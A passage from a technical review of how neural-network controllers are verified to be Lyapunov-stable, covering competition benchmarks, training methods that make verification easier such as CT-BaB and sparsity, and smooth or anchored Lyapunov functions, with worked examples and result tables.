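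With the same number of splits, splitting intermediate states as well as the starting box made the final set of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting the starting box alone, but took 15% to 25% longer. A discrete-time Lyapunov check has a similar structure, with V added at the end of a single step, so the technique could plausibly help there too.

### A shared benchmark

Published run times are hard to compare because each group trains its own networks and uses its own computers. The annual competition VNN-COMP gives every tool the same problems on machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark called LSNC-ReLU for verifying the stability of a planar quadrotor with a neural controller.

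LSNC-ReLU uses only ReLU networks. A small one, fitted to the quadrotor's motion, serves as the dynamics, so the verifier doesn't have to bound sines or cosines. The report lists six inputs and 275 parameters. Each of the 80 problems covers the states in a randomly chosen ring, where V lies between two values. The time limits total 0.6 hours, about 27 seconds per problem. The benchmark tests speed on small pieces of a stability check. A proof would apply to the fitted network, not to the quadrotor's equations. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed the benchmark, and the developers of five of the 13 competing tools did not list it among the benchmarks they entered.

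Across all 24 benchmarks in the main track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points, Vibecheck scored 2,279, and third-placed PyRAT scored 1,814. Most of these benchmarks are for tasks such as image classification, and a correct answer within the time limit earns the same points regardless of how long it takes. The overall ranking is therefore only indirect evidence of how well these tools perform on Lyapunov checks.

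A second benchmark, Cersyve, is closer to the problem. It contains safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. Each certificate is combined with its system's controller and dynamics in one network, and the verifier has to check whether the certificate is valid over the whole bounded state space. Six of the 12 certificates are valid.

| Tool | Valid certificates proved | Invalid certificates refuted |
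|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for violations with PGD and then applies bound propagation once, without splitting. It refuted all the invalid certificates but proved none of the six valid ones. α,β-CROWN uses the same kind of bounds with splitting and proved all six, so splitting appears essential even for these fairly small problems.

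The competition also checks whether the tools' results are correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Bound propagation is sound in exact arithmetic, but bugs or rounding errors in the program that computes the bounds can make a certificate invalid.

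## Can training produce networks that are easier to verify?

Training can make a neural controller much easier to verify. The clearest gains come from including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. For a planar quadrotor, this cut verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the certified region more than 16 times as large. Other methods change the linear regions more directly by reducing their number, enlarging them, or stopping neurons from switching. Experiments with these methods use classifiers or models of a machine's dynamics, and do not measure how long Lyapunov verification takes.

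### Merging similar neurons

At the end of their study of the pendulum network, Robinson and colleagues proposed a way to remove its redundant small regions. A penalty during training would pull the weights of similar neurons in the same layer together, and engineers would then merge neurons whose weights had become almost equal. Where the network was inaccurate, they could instead split a neuron in two to add a boundary. Robinson and colleagues did not test either step in the paper.

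Merging five pairs among the pendulum network's 15 first-layer neurons would lower the maximum number of regions for that layer from 121 to 56, because removing one of n lines in general position removes n regions.

The effect on the output can be small. Suppose that two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂ feed a single output with positive weights a₁ and a₂. The neuron max(0, a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) gives the same result wherever both are on or both are off, so the output changes only in the strip where one is on and the other is off. For example,

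max(0, x − 0.50) + max(0, 2x − 1.02)

becomes max(0, 3x − 1.52), with an error of at most 0.007 between the old boundaries at 0.50 and 0.51. The command at the equilibrium does not change unless the equilibrium lies in the strip. This matters because the decrease condition has almost no margin there.

The two neurons in this example have nearly the same boundary, but one has weights about twice as large as the other's. A penalty on the difference between their raw weights would be large despite this similarity, so training should scale each neuron's weights to the same length before comparing them. Merging the neurons also fails if their outgoing weights have opposite signs. For example, max(0, x − 0.50) − max(0, x − 0.51) rises to 0.01 and stays there, which no single neuron can reproduce.

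Merging neurons is riskier in a ReLU Lyapunov function V. For the lightly damped pendulum, V needs at least 88 linear pieces around the equilibrium, which requires 44 boundaries about four degrees apart. Neighbouring neurons look like near-duplicates, but merging one pair leaves only 86 pieces, too few for a valid V.

### Removing weights from a model of aluminium smelting

Lundby and colleagues shrank their aluminium-smelting networks with ℓ1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pushes many weights close to zero, and a pruning step can then delete them. The networks predict how fast the eight states of a smelting cell change. The training data came from a simulator, with control inputs varied randomly to cover more than normal operation.

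The original network had hidden layers of 15, 14 and 12 neurons. The strongest penalty removed 93% of the weights on average and left about six neurons in each hidden layer. This lowers the layer-by-layer upper bound on the number of linear regions from about 2.2 × 10¹² to 262,144. Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than such bounds allow, and the paper does not give the actual counts.

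In 63 of 100 trained networks, the part that predicts the first state had only one neuron in each hidden layer. Such a chain of three ReLU neurons can have up to four linear regions, and its output is linear only if all three neurons stay on throughout the operating range. Lundby and colleagues conclude that this part has a single region by setting n = 1 in the bound n^(dL), but that bound leaves out constant factors. They acknowledge that the sparse networks miss some of the nonlinear dynamics, and suggest that the penalty may have been too strong.

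The loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty and the amount of data. The table gives the median error of forecasts over 200 time steps, relative to networks trained without a penalty. All the networks in it had 200,000 training samples.

| Penalty strength | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | about 7 |

With the two smallest training sets, even the strongest penalty gave more accurate forecasts than no penalty. With plenty of data, a mild penalty still helped, but the strongest one increased the error sevenfold. The 93% reduction applies to the strongest penalty, and the paper doesn't report how many weights the milder ones removed. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a network trained on plenty of data can lose most of its weights and stay accurate.

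A network with one linear region would be the easiest to verify, since solving a single matrix equation shows whether a linear system is stable. But the proof would apply to a model that leaves out the nonlinear behaviour of the real machine.

### Two other meanings of "stability"

In a follow-up paper, *Sparse neural networks with skip-connections for identification of aluminum electrolysis cell*, Lundby, Robinson and colleagues (2023) added skip connections, which feed the network's inputs directly into every hidden layer. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 25 neurons, with and without skip connections and with and without the ℓ1 penalty. They trained ten networks of each type on each of three data sets. Each network then forecast 100 test trajectories of 5,000 steps. A forecast counted as a blow-up if its error, averaged over the eight states, exceeded three standard deviations.

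Up to 41% of the forecasts from ordinary dense networks blew up. For sparse networks with skip connections trained on the smallest data set, only 3 of 1,000 did. Among long forecasts that did not blow up, these networks were also up to ten times as accurate as the others.

The paper does not report how many weights or regions the sparse networks had. Skip connections could add regions. In an ordinary network, wherever every neuron in one layer is off, the later layers receive a constant input and add no boundaries. Skip connections still pass the state to those later layers, so they can add boundaries there.

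Both papers claim that sparsity improves stability, but neither uses the word in Lyapunov's sense. In the 2022 paper, stability means that training gives consistent results from different initial weights. In the 2023 paper, it means that the forecasts stay bounded. Neither paper includes a search for a Lyapunov function, and bounded forecasts from 100 starting states do not prove that forecasts from other states stay bounded. The forecasts also use control inputs recorded in the test trajectories, so they do not show how the model would behave in a closed loop, where a controller responds to the predicted state.

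### Larger regions around chosen points

Training can also keep the boundaries between linear regions away from chosen inputs. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) defines the margin at a point as the radius of the largest ball around it that fits inside its linear region. To compute the margin, the paper divides the absolute value of each neuron's input z by the length of z's gradient with respect to the network's input, then takes the smallest result over all neurons.

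For the three-neuron controller from the first section, the point (0.2, 0.2) is 0.2 from the boundaries of the first two neurons. The third neuron has z = −0.1 and a gradient of length √2, so its boundary is the closest, at about 0.07, and this distance is the margin.

The margin is hard to maximize directly because it depends only on the nearest boundary. Lee and colleagues therefore use a smoother penalty that can include every neuron. For each neuron, the penalty adds the squared length of z's gradient to a term that applies when z is between −1 and 1. Both parts push the neuron's boundary away from the chosen point.

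They tested this on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits. The last column of the table shows how many of the network's linear regions contained at least one of the 10,000 test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Median margin | Linear pieces among the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With a weaker penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With a stronger penalty | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

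The median margin grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. The full penalty made each training step take about 20 times as long, but an approximation that samples a few input directions reduced this to a little over twice as long. The effect was much smaller on an 18-layer photograph classifier, whose gradient still changed close to a typical image. The median of the largest gradient change found fell by only 6%.

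Lee and colleagues note that Croce and colleagues independently found a similar formula for the margin and used it to train small networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong output. Lee and colleagues ran all their own tests on classifiers of digits, speakers and photographs.

For a controller, the equilibrium would be the most useful point to choose. A margin of 0.05 there would make the controller affine within that distance of the equilibrium. If the machine's dynamics are also close to linear in that ball, a quadratic Lyapunov function could then prove stability in the area around the equilibrium that verifiers usually exclude. The same method cannot move the boundaries between a ReLU Lyapunov function's linear regions away from the equilibrium, because those boundaries have to meet there.

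Maximizing the margin between chosen states and region boundaries could make verification harder away from those states. If the chosen states are 0.1 apart on a line, a boundary between two of them can be at most 0.05 from the nearest one. Training would then push boundaries towards the midpoints, where they could crowd together and form thin regions that a Lyapunov proof also has to cover.

### Keeping neurons from switching

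For many verifiers, the number of undecided neurons matters more than the number of regions. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to make their resistance to adversarial examples easier to verify. Making the weights sparse was enough to make some intractable verification problems tractable. Encouraging "ReLU stability" then sped up verification by a further factor of 4 to 13.

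A ReLU is called stable if it stays on or stays off over the whole set of inputs being checked. This is a third meaning of "stability", unrelated to the behavior of a closed loop.

The idea does not carry over directly to a Lyapunov check, which must cover a whole box of states rather than the small neighbourhood of one input that a robustness check covers. A neuron that never switches in the box adds no kink to the controller there. If training stopped every neuron from switching, the controller would be affine over the whole box, and using a neural network would bring no benefit.

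ReLU stability is a more sensible goal on small boxes than on large ones. All three neurons of the example controller are undecided on the box from −1 to 1, but none are when x₁ and x₂ are both between 0.5 and 1. A training method for controllers could split the state space first and then reduce the number of undecided neurons in each part.

Sparse weights are easier to carry over, and Yang and colleagues already use an ℓ1 penalty when they train controllers.

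### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

Counterexample-guided training corrects a network at individual states, so it can remove every violation a search finds and still leave a network whose bounds are too loose for a quick proof.

For example, a network might contain two identical neurons, max(0, x), with outgoing weights c and −c. Their contributions always cancel, so they cannot cause a counterexample. But bound propagation relaxes each neuron separately, and on the box from −1 to 1 it can only show that the sum of their contributions is at most c/2. With c = 10, the pair adds 5 to the bound without changing the network's output. Training on the bound penalizes a large c, while training on counterexamples does not.

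*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CT-BaB, a method that trains on such bounds. CT-BaB computes an upper bound on the worst violation over a box of states, using the same kind of bound propagation as the verifier α,β-CROWN. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the controller and V to lower the bound. Researchers had already used this approach, called certified training, to make classifiers robust. Shi and colleagues believe they are the first to use it for Lyapunov-stable controllers.

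A bound over the whole state space would be far too loose to train on, so CT-BaB splits the space as it goes:

1. Divide the region of interest into a grid of boxes. The pendulum starts with 58,080 boxes.
2. For each box, compute the upper bound on the violation and add any positive part to the loss. A gradient search also looks for an actual violation in the box, which contributes to the loss with a small weight.
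3. Update the controller and V to reduce the loss.
4. After each pass through the data, halve every box whose bound is still positive. The program tries each dimension and chooses the one that gives the lowest loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then run α,β-CROWN on the finished networks. The verifier can start from the boxes that training has already made.

The violation follows the rule of Yang and colleagues, which exempts states where V is at least the threshold ρ. With this rule alone, training could reduce the violation by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states certified. CT-BaB therefore samples random states and adds a penalty when too few of them have V below ρ.

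Yang and colleagues use a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller, to help choose the states they want to certify. CT-BaB's penalty needs no such reference controller. However, the CT-BaB paper does not describe how the neural controller's weights are initialized, so it is unclear how much the method depends on initialization.

Splitting only the difficult boxes saves a lot of memory. For the quadrotor with lidar, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to 20.4 million during training. Halving every original box twice along each of the eight dimensions would have produced 2.9 billion.

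### How much faster is verification?

The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues. The first three time columns cover verification only, and the last column shows how much larger CT-BaB's certified region is.

| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB, starting from the whole box | CT-BaB, starting from the training boxes | Ratio of certified volumes |
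|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 144 s | 49 s | 16.5 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | over 12 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 |

The planar quadrotor gives the best evidence that the trained networks themselves are easier to verify. Even without the boxes from training, verification was about 27 times as fast as before and covered a much larger region. The certified region was also much larger for the quadrotor with lidar, but α,β-CROWN finished within the 12-hour limit only when it started from the training boxes, so the speed-up there depends on reusing work from training.

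In high dimensions, a modest increase in width produces a large increase in volume. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The certified region for the planar quadrotor still fills only about 1% of its box.

CT-BaB also succeeded on the planar drone that Wu and colleagues' corrected code could not handle. Training took an hour and verification 16 seconds.

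After training, a verifier still has to complete the proof. For the quadrotor with lidar, 94% of the boxes passed by the end of training, and α,β-CROWN visited another 2.7 billion subproblems to verify the rest. The pendulum with a strong motor required only 12 subproblems. Shi and colleagues have tested the method only on systems with up to eight dimensions, and they warn that verification may still fail after training. They suggest splitting on neurons as well as states to reach higher dimensions.

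V is a neural network only for the two-dimensional systems, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, so the gains on the quadrotors were not obtained with a ReLU Lyapunov function.

### What does easier verification cost?

Longer training offsets some or all of the time saved in verification. For the planar quadrotor, training took 1.5 hours instead of 8.1 minutes, and the total rose from 1.24 hours with Yang and colleagues' method to 1.51. For the quadrotor with lidar, training took two hours instead of 7.5 minutes, but the total fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8.

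It is not known whether training networks to be easier to verify worsens control performance. Shi and colleagues report that their controllers have larger certified regions, which is one aspect of performance, but they don't report how quickly the machine settles, how much energy it uses or how well it handles disturbances.

Removing too many regions from a controller would reduce its performance. Even limiting a linear command to what a motor can deliver requires a kink at each limit. The linear controller in Dai and colleagues' quadrotor simulations lacked these kinks, which helps explain why it failed much more often than the small ReLU controller.

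It is also unclear how much of CT-BaB's gain comes from changes to the linear regions. Shi and colleagues use the same network sizes as Yang and colleagues, so size does not explain the gain. But the controllers, Lyapunov functions and certified regions all differ, and the paper doesn't report the number of linear regions or undecided neurons. The method may have spread out crowded boundaries or just made the networks less steep.

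A direct test would be to train the same controller design twice, with and without a penalty that reduces the number of regions. The same verifier, running on the same computer, would have to certify both versions over the same set of states and at the same rate of decrease in the Lyapunov function. Researchers could then compare verification time, number of regions and control performance. None of the studies discussed in this section makes that comparison.

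## Does a smooth Lyapunov function avoid the problem?

A smooth Lyapunov function V has no kinks and can be quadratic at the equilibrium, so it needs no thin regions there. But a ReLU controller still has its linear regions, and the gradient of V varies inside every box a verifier checks. Recent methods limit how sharply V can curve and have certified systems with up to eight state variables, though certifying the largest took 9.5 hours.

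### What smoothness gives and what it costs

A smooth V has a gradient at every state, so the condition ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 applies unchanged on region boundaries. Near the equilibrium, one quadratic piece can replace the dozens of pieces that a piecewise affine V may need.

A verifier can also use Taylor's theorem. Suppose the slope of a function Φ changes at a rate of at most H. On a box with midpoint m and half-widths v,

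Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½H|v|²,

where the middle term adds up each slope's size times the half-width. Halving the box divides the last term by four. A function with a kink has no finite H, so this bound is unavailable for a ReLU network.

With a smooth V, however, the verifier has to bound V's gradient together with the dynamics. In the worked example from the first section, V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² falls at a rate of at least 0.10 everywhere in a box 0.2 wide centred on (0.4, −0.2). A program that bounds each component of the gradient and of the velocity separately, then multiplies, can show only that V rises no faster than 0.06. If V were affine with the constant gradient (1, 0), its rate of change would be x₂, and the same program would find the exact bound of −0.1.

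The Taylor bound recovers most of the precision lost by a simpler bound that uses only the steepest slope on the whole box from −1 to 1. V falls at the rate x₁² + x₂², which is 0.2 at the midpoint and has H = 2. The Taylor bound subtracts 0.12 for the slope at the midpoint and 0.02 for the curvature, and the result, 0.2 − 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.06, is positive, which proves that V decreases. The simpler bound gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which does not prove that V decreases.

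### Rounding off a ReLU

The obvious way to make a ReLU network smooth is to replace each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(kz))/k, where k sets the sharpness. Softplus differs from ReLU by at most (ln 2)/k, and its second derivative is at most k/4. Both maxima occur at z = 0, so increasing k to fit ReLU more closely also makes softplus bend more sharply there.

The table shows what happens to the narrow spike from the first section, which is 0.030 high when c = 1.

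| Sharpness k | Largest error per neuron | Largest curvature per neuron | Height of the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 250 | 0.029 |

A blunt softplus changes the function by nearly erasing the spike. A softplus sharp enough to keep the spike has a curvature of about 500 at the peak, so the boxes can be only about 0.013 wide if the last Taylor term is to stay below 0.01. A verifier that uses one curvature bound for the whole state space needs boxes this small everywhere, even far from the spike.

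Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, smooth the ReLU differently. Their activation is zero for z ≤ 0, z²/(2d) for z between 0 and d, and z − d/2 for larger z. The same tradeoff applies, because a smaller d reduces the maximum error, d/2, but increases the maximum curvature, 1/d. Their design requires an activation that is zero at zero and never negative. Softplus is positive at zero, and subtracting that value would make it negative for negative inputs.

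They build V from a convex network g, shifted and passed through this activation, plus a small multiple of |x|². V is then positive by construction and has no local minimum away from the origin. They also avoid the verification problem by changing the dynamics to suit V. Their model starts with an unrestricted network f̂ and corrects it wherever V would not fall fast enough:

f = f̂ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f̂ + αV)/|∇V|².

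For example, let V = x₁² + x₂² and α = 1. At (1, 0), a predicted velocity of (1, 1) would make V increase at a rate of 2. The correction changes the velocity to (−0.5, 1), so V decreases at a rate of αV = 1.

This method works for systems of any size. Manek and Kolter modelled a chain of eight pendulums, with 16 state variables, and the stability guarantee needed no verifier. But the method applies only to a model that can be changed during training, and cannot show that a given machine and controller are stable. The formula is also undefined at the equilibrium, where ∇V is zero and it divides zero by zero. The corrected dynamics are continuous there if f̂ is zero at the origin, but Manek and Kolter's stability theorem does not require this.

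### Tanh certificates and SMT solvers

When the dynamics are fixed, V has to be checked. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) uses a tanh network for V and checks it with dReal, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver searches for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If it reports that none exists, V is valid.

These early certificates had only one hidden layer. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) attributes this to the limits of the verifiers, and its tests support that explanation. For a pendulum and a tanh V with 128 neurons per hidden layer, dReal proved positivity in 0.06 seconds with one hidden layer and 55 seconds with two, but did not finish within an hour with three. All three networks are smooth, but dReal doesn't use their derivatives to tighten its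 bounds. The paper also reports that training with the 2019 method did not converge in a reasonable time for systems with four or more state variables.

### Networks with limited curvature

Wei and colleagues use Lipschitz networks, whose layers keep the output from changing faster than a chosen limit γ. Multiplying a Lyapunov function V by a positive constant gives another valid Lyapunov function, so a limit on V's slope alone does not rule out any system on a bounded domain.

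The limit on slope also gives a limit on curvature. For the simplest of their layer designs, the curvature of V is at most

γ^(3/2) × s × (number of hidden layers),

where s is the largest curvature of the activation, about 0.77 for tanh. The bound for the design in their main experiments is about 2.8 times as large. Neither bound depends on the number of neurons per layer, whereas widening a ReLU network usually adds linear regions. They derive a similar limit on the third derivative, which allows a Taylor bound with one more term.

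The verifier splits the state space into boxes. For each box, it uses the best of three bounds, which are based on the first, second and third derivatives. The table gives the time to check the decrease condition for a Lyapunov function V with one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

| System | State variables | Radius of excluded ball | dReal | Wei and colleagues, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.3 | about 989 s, or over 1 hour | 0.7 s |
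| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 0.2 | 3.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.5 | about 107 s, or over 1 hour | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.05 | over 4 hours | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.12 | over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Four-joint arm | 8 | 0.24 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

In the two rows with two dReal results, dReal finished some of the four trials and timed out on the others. α,β-CROWN checked the pendulum in 4.4 seconds but failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems. Those failures are weak evidence of how fast bound propagation could be.

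The best evidence that the higher-order bounds help is that the same program, using the slope bound alone, did not finish the pole-on-a-cart problem within four hours. On the pendulum, however, the slope bound alone was faster, taking 0.2 seconds, because the extra derivatives take time to compute.

Depth still makes the check harder. For the cart, it took 13 seconds when V had one hidden layer, 29 with two, and 78 with three. Halving the slope limit on V cut the quadrotor's time from 506 seconds to 293, partly because the check became less strict. Wei and colleagues point out that a smaller limit also shrinks V, so a fixed numerical tolerance becomes larger relative to V.

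That tolerance weakens some of the proofs. The program reports success when its upper and lower bounds agree to within 10⁻⁶, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. The quadrotor and arm certificates require V to fall at a rate of only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the origin, so within a distance of 1 the program could stop by this rule without ruling out a slight rise in V. The pendulum certificate does not have this weakness because it requires a rate of at least 0.006 outside its excluded ball.

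The proofs also allow for disturbances such as wind or friction. They add the largest possible effect of the disturbance, |∇V·G| times its maximum size, to V's rate of change, where G describes how the disturbance enters the dynamics. Because a steady wind would shift the equilibrium, the proofs guarantee that the state ends up in a small set around the excluded ball, rather than that it converges to the origin. For the arm, this ball is fairly large, with a radius of 0.24 in a box that extends 0.5 from the origin in its narrowest direction.

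### A ReLU controller with a smooth certificate

The quadrotor and arm controllers in these tests are ReLU networks with 32 hidden neurons, so the closed loop has kinks even though V is smooth. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor proofs also combine a quadratic V with a leaky ReLU controller.

Using a smooth Lyapunov function V avoids the hardest part of the problem, because thin regions in the controller then do little harm unless they change the command noticeably.

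A verifier still cannot apply Taylor's theorem to a ReLU controller. Wei and colleagues expand V and the machine's dynamics around the midpoint of each box, and assume only that the command changes no faster than the controller's slope limit. Their bound does not depend on the number of linear regions. The slope limit also restricts how high a spike thin regions can form. With the arm controller's limit of 3, a spike 0.06 wide can be at most 0.09 high.

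Using a slope limit for the controller requires smaller boxes, because the controller's term shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box, whereas the curvature term shrinks with its square. For the upright pendulum from the first section, with torque −2x₁, V falls at the rate 0.25 at (0.5, 0). If the verifier uses the controller's true slope limit, 2, a box centred there can be about 0.18 wide. If it uses 38, the limit Wei and colleagues set for their own pendulum controller, the box can be only about 0.018 wide, and covering the same area takes about 100 times as many boxes.

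A verifier could use larger boxes by computing how steep the controller is in each one. To do this, it would have to determine which neurons can switch there, and closely spaced region boundaries would again loosen its bounds.

### Smooth does not mean polynomial

Before neural networks, the usual smooth candidates were polynomials. Some stable systems have a smooth Lyapunov function but no polynomial one. A simple example is a system that Yarbrough and colleagues use as a benchmark:

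dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

The function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² is smooth, positive away from the origin and grows without limit in every direction. With s = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), which lies between 0 and 1, its rate of change is

−2[(x₂ − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Both terms in the bracket are non-negative, and they are both zero only at the origin. V therefore proves that every trajectory converges.

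Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial can do the same. The proof in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) compares a candidate's values at two points on a trajectory. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the explicit solution, which shows that a trajectory starting at (k, ak) reaches (e^(a(k−1)), a) at time ln k. As k grows, a polynomial's value at the starting point increases no faster than a power of k, while its value at the later point increases exponentially, for any a such that the polynomial depends on x₁ when x₂ = a. For large enough k, the polynomial has therefore increased along the trajectory.

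Starting from (10, 10), for instance, x₁ grows to about 8,100 before it falls. At that peak, x₁² + x₂² has risen from 200 to about 66 million, while the logarithmic V has fallen from 104.6 to 19.0.

The obstacle arises far from the origin. The quadratic x₁² + x₂² decreases wherever x₂ < 1, except at the origin. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem by Peet that polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the equilibrium have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded sets. In tests by Yarbrough and colleagues, FOSSIL found a polynomial V for the box from −10 to 10 in 11.6 seconds. When they widened the range of x₁ to between −100 and 100, it did not finish within an hour.

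Other stable systems have no analytic Lyapunov function, even near the equilibrium. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) describes such a system with two state variables. Liu and Fitzsimmons found a simpler example with cubic dynamics in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026).

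An ordinary network of tanh or softplus neurons is an analytic function. If a system has no analytic Lyapunov function around its equilibrium, such a network cannot be a Lyapunov function all the way to the equilibrium, however large it is. This problem cannot arise when the linearized closed loop is asymptotically stable, because a quadratic Lyapunov function then works near the equilibrium.

### Anchoring the network at the equilibrium

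Even when an analytic V exists, training a network to decrease all the way to the equilibrium is difficult because the margin vanishes there. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, solves this by multiplying a known local Lyapunov function V₀, the anchor, by a network term:

H(x) = V₀(x)·e^(G(x)), where G(x) = N(x) − N(0)

and N is a tanh network. H is positive away from the origin whatever the weights are. Near the origin G is close to zero, so H behaves like the anchor.

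H also decreases near the origin for every choice of weights. The rate of change of ln H is the sum of two terms:

∇V₀·f/V₀ + ∇G·f.

In the linear worked example, with its quadratic V as the anchor, the first term is at most −0.55 everywhere except at the origin. The second term is at most 1.62·g·|x|, where g is the largest slope of G, so it vanishes as x approaches the origin. H must therefore decrease wherever 0 < |x| < 0.34/g. If g = 1, this proves without a solver that H decreases throughout a ball of radius 0.34, except at the origin. If g = 10, the radius shrinks to 0.034, so a steeper network leaves a larger region for the solver to check.

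Liu extends this argument to nonlinear dynamics by bounding the terms beyond the leading one. The leading term must be stable and homogeneous, but not necessarily linear. Homogeneous means that scaling the state by r scales the velocity by a fixed power of r. A solver then checks the shell between the inner ball and the edge of the certified set. Together, the two steps prove convergence to the equilibrium without excluding a ball around it.

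The anchor can be the usual quadratic function or a separate network whose output depends on the state's direction and scales with a power of the state's distance from the origin. The network anchor need not be analytic at the origin, so it can handle systems like the cubic one.

Liu certified two systems, each with two state variables. Both use a network anchor and a correction network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

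| System | dReal, 48 parallel jobs | α,β-CROWN, one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Model of two connected generators | 1,045 s | 20 s |
| Cubic system with added higher-order terms | 346 s | 53 s |

Liu also proves that anchored networks can certify sets that come as close as desired to the whole region of attraction. The theorem does not give the required network size or a training method.

For a system with ten state variables, Liu tested about a million random states. Half of them lay in the proposed set, and H decreased at every one. Liu calls this numerical evidence, not a formal proof, and says that such high-dimensional certificates are still hard to verify with either dReal or α,β-CROWN.

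None of the three examples has a neural controller, and the theory assumes continuously differentiable dynamics, which a ReLU controller usually rules out. The inner-ball argument could still apply if the equilibrium lies inside one of the controller's linear regions, because the controller is then affine nearby. The solver would still have to check the remaining regions in the outer shell.
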